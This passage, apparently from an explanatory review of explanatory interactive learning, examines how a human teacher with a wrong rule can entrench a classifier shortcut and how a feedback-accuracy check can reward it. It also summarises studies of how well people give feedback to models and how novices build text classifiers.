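The teacher who goes by size adds 200 wrong labels, far fewer than the number of real images, but each one trains the model to ignore the cells. No correct labels offset them, whereas 400 correct labels partly offset the coin-tosser's 100 wrong ones. The effect would be worse under the 2023 rule, which would also add the 800 resized follicles to the training data with wrong labels.

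The method's own quality check would not catch this. Since ordinary validation accuracy can reward a shortcut, Bender and colleagues measure progress by what they call feedback accuracy:

feedback accuracy = counterfactuals the teacher accepts / all counterfactuals shown

Bender and colleagues calculate feedback accuracy on counterfactuals made from the validation images and use it to decide which version of the model to keep. This works well with a sound teacher. In the blond hair experiment, feedback accuracy rose along with accuracy on unbiased test images, while ordinary validation accuracy fell.

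But the score measures how often the model agrees with the teacher. If the validation images have the same mix as the table, the faulty model starts at 20% with the teacher who counts layers and at 80% with the teacher who goes by size. As the second teacher's feedback pushes the model further towards size, the score climbs towards 100%, and the team keeps the version that relies most on the size shortcut.

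A team could test its teachers first by asking them to classify unaltered follicles that an expert has already classified. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, since the teacher who goes by size would get 82% and might well pass. That teacher's mistakes would show the reliance on size, because they would include all 155 large primordial follicles and all 117 small growing ones. But someone would have to notice what the mistakes have in common, which requires naming the feature, a step the method was supposed to avoid.

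Adding more teachers would not help if they all relied on size, because they would all make the same mistake. The clinicians who read meaning into drawings of eyes could not correct one another for the same reason.

### How good ordinary feedback is

Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments with 713 participants in total to test whether people give worse feedback when a model's mistakes come early or late. Nourani and colleagues had earlier found that people who saw a system perform well at first relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves, but those participants could not correct the system.

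In the new experiments, participants saw heavily blurred photographs that each contained a face. A box showed which part of the photograph had supposedly led a model to detect the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. There was no real model, so the researchers could decide when the boxes would be wrong.

On average, people's final boxes covered about 76% of the face in the first experiment and 78% in the second session of the other experiment. In the first experiment, coverage was 88% for easy photographs and 62% for hard ones. It was also lower when the model's box was wrong (69%) than when it was right (80%), and a correction depends on the cases where the model was wrong. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because confirming a correct box gives perfect coverage without any dragging.

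The order in which people saw the model's mistakes hardly mattered. The clearest effect was on hard photographs, where people who had seen most of the wrong boxes early followed the model's wrong boxes slightly less. Their own boxes overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. Trust ratings did not differ. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for explanatory interactive learning, and the evidence is good for this task.

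The instructions told participants that the box should enclose the face, so their task was to apply a rule they already had. They resemble a follicle teacher who knows to count layers but sometimes miscounts. The experiments are therefore good evidence about scattered mistakes but almost no evidence about unknown shortcuts, where the teacher may have the wrong rule. The model was fictitious, so the experiments also don't show how much a real one would have improved.

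### Teaching the teachers

Novices might be able to borrow useful habits from experienced teachers. For *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, a 2019 study from Microsoft Research, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos first watched six experts build text classifiers by choosing articles, labelling them and defining lists of keywords for the model to use. The experts started with clear examples, then moved on to articles that the model classified with low confidence. Once the model separated the two classes well, they tried to make it fail by changing how they searched and looking for articles it misclassified.

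The researchers turned these habits into short messages, such as a suggestion to look for likely errors. They then recruited 24 people with little or no machine-learning experience and gave them about 15 minutes of training videos and a quiz. The participants spent 45 minutes building a classifier for articles about travel, and only some of them received the messages. Three experts did the same task for comparison.

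The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged articles that are about travel with the share of travel articles that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Group | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.29 |
| Novices with guidance | 0.24 |
| Novices without guidance | 0.22 |

Wall and colleagues say that the novices came close to the experts, and the median scores were in the expected order. But the difference between guided and unguided novices was not significant (p = 0.34), and three experts are too few for a firm comparison. All the scores were also low. The researchers acknowledge that a 45-minute session may be too short for differences in skill to show.

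The novices lacked machine-learning expertise but not domain expertise. Most people know what a travel article is, and participants who were unsure could ask the researchers. The results therefore fit the claim that teaching a model depends more on knowing the subject than on knowing algorithms, but they don't show what happens when teachers lack both.

The study provides only indirect evidence about shortcuts. The researchers did not plant a spurious feature, and they scored the classifiers on the same collection of 90,000 articles that participants had worked with. A keyword that correlated with travel only in that collection would therefore have raised the score.

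Two of the experts' habits still look useful. One is marking an article that is hard to label as "decide later". The human teachers in the counterfactual experiments had only two choices, and a third button for doubtful cases would keep some scattered mistakes out of the training data. It would not help with the teacher who judges by size, because that teacher has no doubts and would not use it.

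The other is trying to break a model that seems finished. Wall and colleagues noticed that unguided novices often did not know what to do once their model fitted all the training examples. For *What are they not telling me?*, Cinca, Costanza and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 novices after a tutorial on machine learning. Some thought models were less biased than people, though participants also recognised that the choice of input features can introduce bias. A novice who trusts models like this has even less reason to keep testing one that makes no visible mistakes. Yet seven of the nine faulty models that Delzer and Bender set out to correct had fitted their training data perfectly.
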